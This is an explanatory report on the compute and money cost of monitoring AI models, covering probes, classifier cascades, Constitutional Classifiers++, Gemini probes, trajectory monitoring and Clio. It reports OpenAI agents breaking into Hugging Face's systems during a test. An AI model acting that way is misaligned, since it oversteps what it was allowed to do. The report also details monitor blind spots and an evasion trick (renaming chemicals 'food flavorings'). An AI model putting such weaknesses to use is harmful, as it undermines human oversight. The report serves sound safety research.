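The same paper cites much larger estimates from Cottier and colleagues, who found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. These raw declines include savings that developers achieved by using more training compute. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, now calls the analysis less than ideal evidence because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is unusually vulnerable to distortion from models having trained on the test questions.

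Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. The price of matching last year's results can therefore fall even while the price of using the best available model rises.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the rising cost of inference will be a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his case and replies to it. Ord starts from the claim that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers must pay for those outputs to get the benefit. Developers can spread the cost of training over more users, but they pay for inference on every use.

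He also thinks more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for more inference. In OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

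Epoch AI accepts much of the first point but says the cost of any particular capability doesn't stay high. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting used about 5 million for the same score. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

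On the second point, Epoch AI considers the evidence too limited to support a figure like 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and there are few data points. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, so the returns seem to depend heavily on the method.

Epoch AI's reply has limits too, several of which Epoch acknowledges. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured price declines may overstate how much prices have fallen for ordinary use. There may also be a size below which models can't work well as general agents. The reply is convincing for work that stays the same from year to year, but less so for a customer who moves to each new model and gives it harder work.

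A task can cost more to run because the task itself is larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes this from spending more compute on the same task. If an agent now does a day's programming instead of an hour's, the higher bill may still be good value, since a person would also charge more for a day's work.

The number of tokens can easily grow faster than their price falls. A chat with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer takes 2,500 tokens. A request to a coding agent with the average number of calls and the median call size that Zhu and colleagues measured would take more than a million, over 400 times as many. Most of them would be cached and therefore cheap, but even if the average price per token fell tenfold, the request would still cost about 40 times as much as the chat.

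Companies sometimes lower the price per task. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of lower prices and greater efficiency. This is the company's own figure for similar work, so it doesn't predict customers' total bills if they respond by giving the model more to do.

So far, usage has grown faster than unit costs have fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. Epoch AI still thinks a shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents with long contexts. It expects this to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards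 smaller ones.

### The bill for monitoring

The cost of a monitor that reads every token grows with use, as does the cost of running the model itself. The developer pays for an evaluation suite once per model version, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people go on to use the model.

Suppose an evaluation suite costs $1 million to run and a monitor costs one cent per million tokens. The monitor becomes the larger expense after 100 trillion tokens, which is 100 days at a trillion tokens a day. Evaluations have become more expensive, since testing an agent requires running many long trajectories. But the developer can choose how many tests to run, whereas the amount of text to monitor depends on how much customers use the model.

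Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of monitoring, because monitors run on the same kinds of chips and benefit from many of the same improvements. But complete monitoring won't get cheaper overall if the number of tokens agents produce grows faster than the price of reading each one falls.

In the first half of 2026, each 1% that monitoring added to Anthropic's cost of serving customers would have been about $24 million, or 0.15% of revenue. Monitoring the company's own use of Claude would have cost extra.

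## What it costs to monitor a call

Engineers usually express the computation a monitor adds as an *overhead*, a percentage of the computation the monitored model uses. The overhead therefore depends on both systems. If a provider stops monitoring a large model and uses the same monitor on a model that needs a fifth of the computation, the overhead rises from 1% to 5%, even though the monitor uses the same amount of computation.

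A developer can have a second language model read the text, retrain a copy of the monitored model's last layers, or attach a probe to its internal states. Their overheads range from about 100% to almost nothing.

### A second model that reads the text

The simplest monitor is another language model. The provider gives it the prompt, the answer or both, and it returns a verdict or a score for whether the text is harmful. It needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads, so a monitor as large as the monitored model uses roughly as much compute as that model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost.

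Monitoring may add proportionally less to the bill than to the FLOP count, because a monitor mostly reads, and input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. Suppose an output token costs three times as much as an input token. A chat with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer then costs as much as 3,500 input tokens. A monitor the same size as the model it monitors reads all 2,500 tokens, which adds about 71% to the cost. If it also writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the increase is about 97%. The monitor also needs its own prompt cache, or it has to reprocess the whole history of a long agent task at every call.

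Providers can save money by using a smaller monitor. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts the overhead at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku is the filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But reducing the computation tends to reduce detection. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak model monitored a strong agent better when it had more computation to reason with, and that this benefit grew faster if the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought.

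### Reusing the model's own computation

A second model used as a monitor repeats much of the work the monitored model has already done. The cheaper designs reuse the results of that work.

A *partly retrained copy* uses the model's original layers to process the text and a separately trained copy of the last layer to classify it. The original last layer is unchanged, so the monitor doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers. In the version built by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the software appends a question about biological weapons to the text, and the retrained layer completes the reply with "harmful" or "not". They report an overhead of 4.25%. Most of this probably comes from processing the appended question, since they report 3% for a probe that uses the same question.

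An *activation probe* is far smaller. After each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, its internal state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the internal state, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer finds w and b by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

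In Llama 3 8B, each state has 4,096 numbers. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 8,000 FLOP per token. The model's forward pass takes about 16 billion FLOP per token, roughly two million times as much. Even a probe that reads all 32 layers needs only about 262,000 FLOP per token. A single-layer probe takes up 8 kilobytes of memory at 16-bit precision and has no KV cache.

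The probe gives every token a score, and the developer has to turn these scores into one verdict. The obvious method is to average them, but this works badly on long texts. If 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. A moving average reduces the problem:

average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1

The monitor then uses the highest value this average reaches in the text. A single token with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.5, while four in a row raise it to 0.94.

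Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these designs on prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from a model during red-teaming. They measured detection mainly at thresholds where a monitor flags between 0.1% and 10% of harmless prompts, since a monitor that flags more is of little use by itself.

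| Monitor | Assumed overhead | Detection compared with separate language models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple average | 0.1% | Worse than a model with 0.6% overhead |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between models with 2% and 9% overhead |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a model with 25% overhead |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the overheads for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative. For the probes, 0.1% is a high estimate, since the FLOP count for a model like Llama 3 8B gives about 0.00005%. The comparison may favor the probes and the retrained layer, because Anthropic could have improved the small language models by training them on more data. The monitors were tested only on prompts, so the results don't show how well they would work on answers.

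### Cascades

A *cascade* combines a cheap monitor with an expensive one. The cheap monitor checks everything and escalates doubtful cases, so the added cost is:

added cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

Suppose a text monitor has an overhead of 25%. If a probe that costs almost nothing escalates 5% of traffic to it, the total overhead is about 1.25%. If the first stage is instead a small language model with 8% overhead, the total is 9.25%, and most of the money is spent on requests that the first stage clears.

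Probes suit the first stage because false alarms do less harm there. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes needed about a millionth as much computation as the language-model monitors they were compared with. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

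Neither result is good enough for a monitor that blocks requests by itself. If 100 of every million requests were harmful, a monitor with the probe's error rates would catch 43 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. In a cascade, a false alarm only triggers more computation in the second stage, so the developer can set the threshold much lower. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probes caught far more high-stakes conversations when they could flag 20–40% of the low-stakes ones.

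In the usual design, however, the second stage checks only the requests that the first stage escalates, so the cascade misses any harmful request that the first stage clears. If a probe escalates 95% of harmful requests and the text monitor catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect text monitor could only raise this to 95%. Lowering the probe's threshold raises that limit, but it also sends more harmless requests to the second stage, which increases the cost.

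Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in tests that, at some settings, a cascade does better than its second stage alone. They think this happens because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the first stage clears some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. With either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, cost fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. That saving is relative to running a monitor as large as the monitored model on every prompt, so the remaining overhead could still be several per cent.

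Attackers can look for weaknesses in any of these monitors, so results on a fixed set of test prompts may overstate how well the monitors work in practice.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses monitors called *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

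*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost of monitoring. The older system had one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers. A user could get around it by asking the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced both with one *exchange classifier* that reads the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but took 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to check the output.

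The next version was a cascade of two language models. The first was about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger model uses 1 unit of computation per request, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, and the smaller model accounts for 77% of that. The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. But a newer model and more efficient software had already cut computation threefold, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

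The final version replaces the smaller language model with a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. By the cascade formula, this uses about 0.055 units instead of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports.

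The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text, and only one may turn harmful later, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave more weight during training to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful, so that harmless openings had little influence. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time to stop one odd token from triggering an alarm.

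| System | Computation (older pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline saving of over 40 times compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, the most expensive version. Compared with the older pair, the saving is about 29 times. The paper also mentions a hundredfold saving over running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything, but that figure comes from an offline test. At the 5.5% escalation rate on real traffic, that saving is about 18 times.

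Anthropic says the classifier adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. This figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, although Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a model that is cheaper to run than Opus 4.

The flag rate of 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, a trial in which a system processes real traffic but its verdicts normally don't affect users. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. Much of that drop seems unrelated to the probe, since the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. The exchange classifier and the cascade of two language models both refused slightly less than the final system.

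### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind published its own study in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its answers, for attempts at cyberattacks. Such attempts are hard to detect because a request to attack a system can look much like an ordinary request to test its security. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

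Three Gemini models, prompted to act as text monitors, served as a comparison. The overall error score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, the probe selected for further work had 2.64%, and the smaller Flash Lite had 3.71%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

The scores for Flash and the probe are close partly because the weighting favours monitors with few false alarms. The probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 13.5%.

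Long prompts were the main problem for simpler probes. When attacks were hidden in prompts filled with computer code, some close to a million tokens long, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Flash Lite missed 55%, so small language models have trouble with long prompts too.

The selected probe computes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Another design, which used the highest individual token scores, missed 0.4% of the attacks but flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts, because a longer text has more chances of containing a token with a misleadingly high score. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

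Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Flash classifies the rest. They report that sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, and that a cascade can beat Flash at about 1/50 of its cost.

These figures probably describe different settings. The probe costs almost nothing, so sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about 1/12 as much as sending all of them. A cost of 1/50 implies sending about 2%. The figures could describe the same setting only if the prompts sent to Flash were much cheaper than average. The margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence that the cascade costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

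The 1/50 is relative to the cost of using Flash to monitor every prompt. Since the monitored model is also Flash, monitoring every prompt would roughly double the cost of processing prompts. The cascade would instead add about 2% to the cost of processing prompts, and less than that to the cost of whole calls.

### When a text monitor is worth the cost

A probe is cheaper, but it isn't necessarily the better detector. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four probes with two text monitors on responses from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The text monitors were Qwen3Guard, a specialised safety model with 4 billion parameters, and a general model with 7 billion that they had fine-tuned for the task.

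On complete responses, the text monitors were slightly more accurate than the probes. Qwen3Guard scored a randomly chosen harmful response from the test set above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the best probe. The gap mattered more once the researchers set a threshold aiming for 5% false alarms. Qwen3Guard then caught 96.8% of harmful responses and flagged 5.6% of safe ones, while the probe caught 98.6% but flagged 19% of safe ones.

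The results were more mixed when the monitors had to score responses during generation. Qwen3Guard flagged 94.8% of harmful responses and 5.8% of safe ones. The best probe for this task flagged 91.3% of harmful responses and 1.7% of safe ones.

Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as this probe, which roughly matches the FLOP estimates. A model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion FLOP per token. Dividing that by 760,000 gives about 10,500 FLOP, roughly what a linear probe uses on a state of 5,000 numbers.

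Probes lose this advantage once the monitored model's internal states are gone. To apply a new probe to last month's traffic, a provider has to run the saved text through the model again. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes about 64 billion FLOP per token, eight times as much as reading the text with Qwen3Guard.

A probe is also specific to the model whose internal states it was trained on, so a new version of the model may need a new probe. A company that buys access to someone else's model normally receives only text, so it cannot use a probe, but it can use a text monitor, which works with any model.

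### Overheads in money

OpenAI has given a figure for a much broader kind of monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI afterwards expanded its monitoring of research models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade that begins with activation classifiers on every token the model generates. The classifiers escalate suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators, each more expensive than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access.

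OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The monitoring covers training and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and all use of its Astra model with tools. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the figure is not 20% of all the company's internal inference. According to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the overhead reflects internal research.

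Activation classifiers use so little computation that the investigators probably account for nearly all of the 20%. If investigating an activity took twice as much computation as the activity itself, for example, OpenAI would reach 20% by escalating a tenth of what it monitors. OpenAI has not published how much computation an investigation takes or what share of activity it escalates. Anthropic's classifiers, which add about 1%, detect help with a narrow group of weapons, while OpenAI's investigators have to judge whether an agent did anything it should not have in long and varied pieces of work.

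In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, "We've shifted a lot of compute," and said it had gone to the new monitoring systems and to alignment research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in his newsletter, thezvi. The Deep View paraphrases it and attributes it to an interview for TIME, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes another part of Altman's comments to Heath. The remark appears to be genuine, but Altman gave no amount, so it adds nothing to the 20% estimate.

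A hypothetical provider spends $10 billion a year on serving, not far above OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025. It would pay roughly the following for each overhead.

| Overhead | Example | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Anthropic's estimate for its probe cascade on Claude Opus 4 | $100 million |
| 4.25% | One retrained layer, on illustrative figures | $425 million |
| 20% | OpenAI's monitoring of research models | $2 billion |
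| 25% | Claude 3.5 Haiku checking Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.5 billion |
| 100% | A text monitor as large as the monitored model | $10 billion |

These amounts apply if the provider monitors all its traffic and cost rises in proportion to computation. They exclude the cost of developing the monitors and paying people to review what they flag.

They also depend on how many kinds of harm the provider looks for. Anthropic's 1% covers one group of weapons, and the Gemini probes cover only cyberattacks. A provider could add probes for ten subjects at almost no cost, but each would escalate some additional traffic. If each probe escalated 5.5% of requests, with no overlap, 55% of traffic would go to the second stage, and the overhead would rise from 1% to about 10%, or $1 billion a year.

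## What a monitor looks at: token, message, trajectory or account

Most of these overheads apply to a monitor that reads each piece of text once. One reading is usually enough for a short chat. With an agent, the monitor may have to go back to earlier steps, because a step that looks harmless can be part of something harmful. Suppose an agent copies a folder of customer records to a temporary location. Agents routinely do this, and a monitor that reads only the copy command has no reason to flag it. If the agent later sends the folder to an address outside the company, the copying was part of a leak.

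A monitor's *granularity* depends on two choices, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls view and cadence. The *view* is the part of the record the monitor reads before giving a score, and the *cadence* is how often it gives one. A provider can choose each independently, so one monitor might read an agent's whole history once an hour while another reads each message by itself as it arrives.

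### Tokens, messages and calls

An activation probe can score every *token*, so the provider can stop an answer partway through. Each score also reflects earlier tokens, because attention has already added information from them to the internal state that the probe reads. That information comes only from the text in the current call, however, and the score cannot reflect what the model has yet to write. The probe must run during the call, while the internal states still exist.

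A *message* may be a user's request, an answer, a request to use a tool or the tool's result. A monitor that reads one message at a time needs only the text. It can catch a message that is harmful on its own, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon, but it misses harm that depends on other messages. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt for this reason.

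A *call* is the natural unit for billing and logging. The provider charges for the tokens in each call, and its servers handle each call as a separate request, so a log usually has one entry per call. A monitor at this level can compare the request with the response. In a chat, the request normally includes the earlier conversation.

A single call is often the wrong unit for judging what someone is trying to do, because an agent usually needs several calls for one task. In the example of the customer records, the agent would issue the command to copy the folder in one call and the command to send it in another. The later call may still contain both steps, because agent software usually resends the history. But a monitor that reads only the new text in each call, to save money, never reads the two steps together. Neither does a monitor that reads the whole call if the software has replaced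 the early steps with a summary.

### Trajectories

A monitor that reads the whole *trajectory* can compare each step with the earlier ones and with what the user asked for. It can detect harm that builds up gradually, or an agent that tries a blocked action again in a different form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor, which the company added after problems with a long-running model.

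Monitoring a trajectory requires a record that links its steps. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database for such records, they often also include the model, the tools and their versions, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. *Agent System Operations* (2026) compares agents with conventional software made up of many small services. For agents, the record needs the inputs and outputs of every step as well as the path between agents and tools, because agents generate those inputs and outputs as they run.

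A provider may have only part of this. If the agent software runs on a customer's computer, the provider receives the text the software sends back, but not a full record of what each command did there. The provider may also have to work out which calls belong to the same task, for example by matching calls that begin with the same text.

Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. Each of these has its own trajectory, and every trajectory may look harmless by itself. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the coordinating agent, because its trajectory contains every request it sent to the others. Even a monitor with a complete trajectory will miss a plan that someone spreads over several sessions or accounts.

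### The cost of rereading

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one trajectory. Add up the tokens that the monitor reads at all its checks and multiply by the price of an input token. Then add up the tokens that it writes and multiply by the price of an output token. In symbols:

cost = κ_in · Σ V_t + κ_out · n · Σ O_t

The sums run over all the checks. V_t is the number of tokens in view at check t, O_t is the number of tokens in one verdict, including any reasoning, and κ_in and κ_out are the input and output prices. The factor n is the number of verdicts per check, for monitors that average several.

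Suppose a trajectory has N messages of m tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads m·N tokens, so the cost rises in proportion to the length. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every message reads

m · (1 + 2 + … + N) = m · N(N + 1)/2

tokens, which grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. For 30 messages of 500 tokens, the figures are as follows. The last column assumes that a token from the prompt cache costs a tenth of the normal price.

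| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Equivalent in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The whole history at every fifth message | 52,500 | 18,750 |
| The whole history at every message | 232,500 | 36,750 |

In the last row, each message costs full price only the first time the monitor reads it, which accounts for 15,000 tokens. The other 217,500 tokens are repeats, and at a tenth of the price they cost as much as 21,750 new tokens.

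At current prices, a tenth of the ordinary input price is realistic for cached input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the company's flagship model, lists input at $10 per million tokens and cached input at $1, and an OpenAI price table has the same ratio for all six chat models it covers. At the Astra rates, rereading the history at each of the 30 messages would cost about $2.33 in total without caching and 37 cents with it. The cloud-cost company CloudZero also reports that writing to the cache costs $12.50 per million tokens, which would raise the figure of 36,750 to about 40,500.

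Caching reduces the growth but doesn't remove it. With 30 messages, the monitor that rereads everything costs about 2.5 times as much as one that reads each message once. With 300 messages, it costs 16 times as much, the equivalent of about 2.4 million full-price tokens.

Limiting a monitor to the last ten messages can cost more than letting it read the whole history. Once the trajectory has more than ten messages, the start of the prompt changes at every check, so the monitor can't reuse its cache. For 30 messages, it uses the equivalent of about 107,000 full-price tokens, nearly three times as many as a monitor that rereads the whole history from the cache. The ten-message limit becomes cheaper only after about 170 messages.

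The text a monitor writes can cost more than the text it reads. If it writes 100 tokens at each of 30 checks, and output costs five times as much as input, as it does for Astra, this adds the equivalent of 15,000 input tokens. Pramod and colleagues averaged five verdicts per check for most of their monitors, which would bring the total to 75,000. They also tested having the monitor reason step by step before giving a score. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, reasoning took 49 to 80 times as many output tokens where they recorded the number, and separated harmful from harmless transcripts slightly better. With Qwen3.6, reasoning took 38 to 113 times as many and did slightly worse.

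Developers often save money by checking less frequently. According to *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, monitors that use a language model to inspect an agent's trajectory typically run periodically. Its main example is Wink, which inspects the trajectory after a fixed number of steps.

Fewer checks also mean fewer false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless trajectory, and the errors are independent, a monitor will flag about 26% of harmless trajectories with 30 checks and about 6% with six. The real difference is probably smaller, because successive checks cover much of the same text and tend to produce the same mistakes.

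### Detecting harm in time

A monitor that recognises a leak after the agent has sent the data is of limited use, however accurate it is. Pramod and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that measures both whether and when a monitor raises a flag. It consists of about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts and covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user spreads a harmful task over several requests that each look harmless. In the other, the agent follows an instruction that came from a tool's result, such as the text of an email, rather than from the user. The benchmark also includes harmless tasks and cases in which the agent refuses.

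The study tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general language models with different prompts, and three were based on specialised safety models. All had access only to text. Each gave suspicion scores as the transcript unfolded, and a score above a chosen threshold counted as a flag.

For harmful transcripts, the benchmark defines a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that achieves the overall goal. Research and unsent drafts come before the window, even if they later prove to have been preparation. In the customer records example, if the agent was allowed to copy the folder, the window would open when the agent announced that it would send the records out. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

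The median window is ten messages long for tasks spread over several requests, but only two for instructions hidden in a tool's result. A monitor that checks every fifth message always checks twice within a ten-message window. It has only a 40% chance of checking within a two-message window that can begin anywhere in the cycle.

The table gives results for four monitors on tasks spread over several requests. All four use Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. *Recall* is the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags at any point. The thresholds let each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

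| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in that message | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| The full history, at every message | The overall intention | 0.956 | 0.166 |
| The full history, at every agent message | The agent's latest action | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Quotations that a first model picks from the history | How suspicious the agent is | 0.932 | 0.495 |

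Reading the history helps with detection, but the monitor with the highest recall, 95.6%, placed its first flag inside the harm window in only 16.6% of cases. Even 16.6% overstates what a provider would get, because each figure comes from the threshold that suits it best. When Pramod and colleagues set a single threshold in advance, using a separate group of harmless transcripts, the same monitor placed its first flag inside the window for 3.8% of harmful transcripts. It flagged 88.8% too early and 1.1% too late, and did not flag the remaining 6.3%.

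Part of the problem was that the monitor scored the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. The window can only start at an agent's message, so such a flag is one message early and doesn't count. Counting only the scores for the agent's messages raised the share inside the window from 0.166 to 0.410, almost the same as for the monitor that judged the agent's latest action.

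Many of the other early flags were reactions to preparation. The researchers examined 21 flags, from three monitors, that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparatory steps that the definition deliberately excludes. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the label was probably a few steps late, and one had no good reason behind it.

Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. It can be a useful signal to examine the rest of the task more closely, but if it stops the agent automatically, it will also stop work that would never have led to harm. To test this, the researchers took harmful transcripts, cut them off where the window opens and added a refusal by the agent. The monitor that judged the overall intention still flagged 95% of these, and the one that judged the latest action flagged 47%. The overall-intention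 monitor gave the refusals themselves an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud makes the conversation look more like fraud.

The question put to the monitor mattered even more for instructions hidden in tool results. Every transcript of this type contains such an instruction, and in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. The monitor that judged overall intention was barely better than chance and gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the highest score. The monitor that judged the latest action read the same history but had a recall of 0.997, and its first flag fell inside the window in 94.9% of cases.

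These percentages may not hold for real traffic. A single Gemma model wrote the continuation of every transcript and made up the tool results. For the tasks spread over several requests, it was also given the harmful goal, which could have given the monitors unintended clues. The researchers looked for signs of such clues and found none, but they can't rule them out. Language models also labelled where the harm began in these tasks. When a model from a second company independently labelled 40 transcripts, its labels matched the original ones on the exact message in 27.

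The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous. A provider with a million harmless trajectories a day would have to handle up to 100,000 false flags. With a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and the two kinds of misuse had no workable threshold when the monitors ran on Gemma 4. The comparison between monitors is more convincing than the absolute figures, because the monitor that looks at the latest action also had the best timing of the three with all the other models on tasks spread over several requests.

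### Accounts

The next level up is the *account*, where a provider can combine evidence from many conversations. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless calls, an ordinary customer who makes 1,000 calls will have about ten flags. An account with 100 flags in 1,000 calls stands out, even if no single call proves misuse. The customer may still be innocent, since a professional security tester may ask borderline questions all day.

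For this the provider needs records that it can link to an account and keep long enough to compare. An account doesn't always correspond to one person, since one person can open several accounts, and a company that builds a product on a model may send thousands of people's requests through a single account. Pramod and colleagues name tasks spread over several sessions as a natural subject for further work, and mention a 2026 system called Meerkat that searches many trajectories at once for failures visible only in aggregate.

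### All traffic

Analyzing all of a provider's traffic can uncover coordinated activity and kinds of use that nobody thought to look for. Having people read every conversation would be impractical and would intrude on users' privacy. Anthropic built a system called Clio to address both problems, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*.

Clio uses a language model to describe each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses the numbers to group similar conversations. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics were known, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

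An example run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. That is much cheaper than repeatedly checking an agent's history, and a provider can reduce the cost further by analysing only a sample.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were automated and working together, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic ran Clio after launching a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, when staff did not know exactly what misuse to expect.

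The system also helped check other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time reveals little about systematic errors like these.

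Clio is a poor tool for finding a single dangerous conversation, because it looks for patterns across many. It also has no access to what people do with the answers. Anthropic excludes some customers from Clio, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic does not take automatic action against accounts based only on the groups Clio finds.

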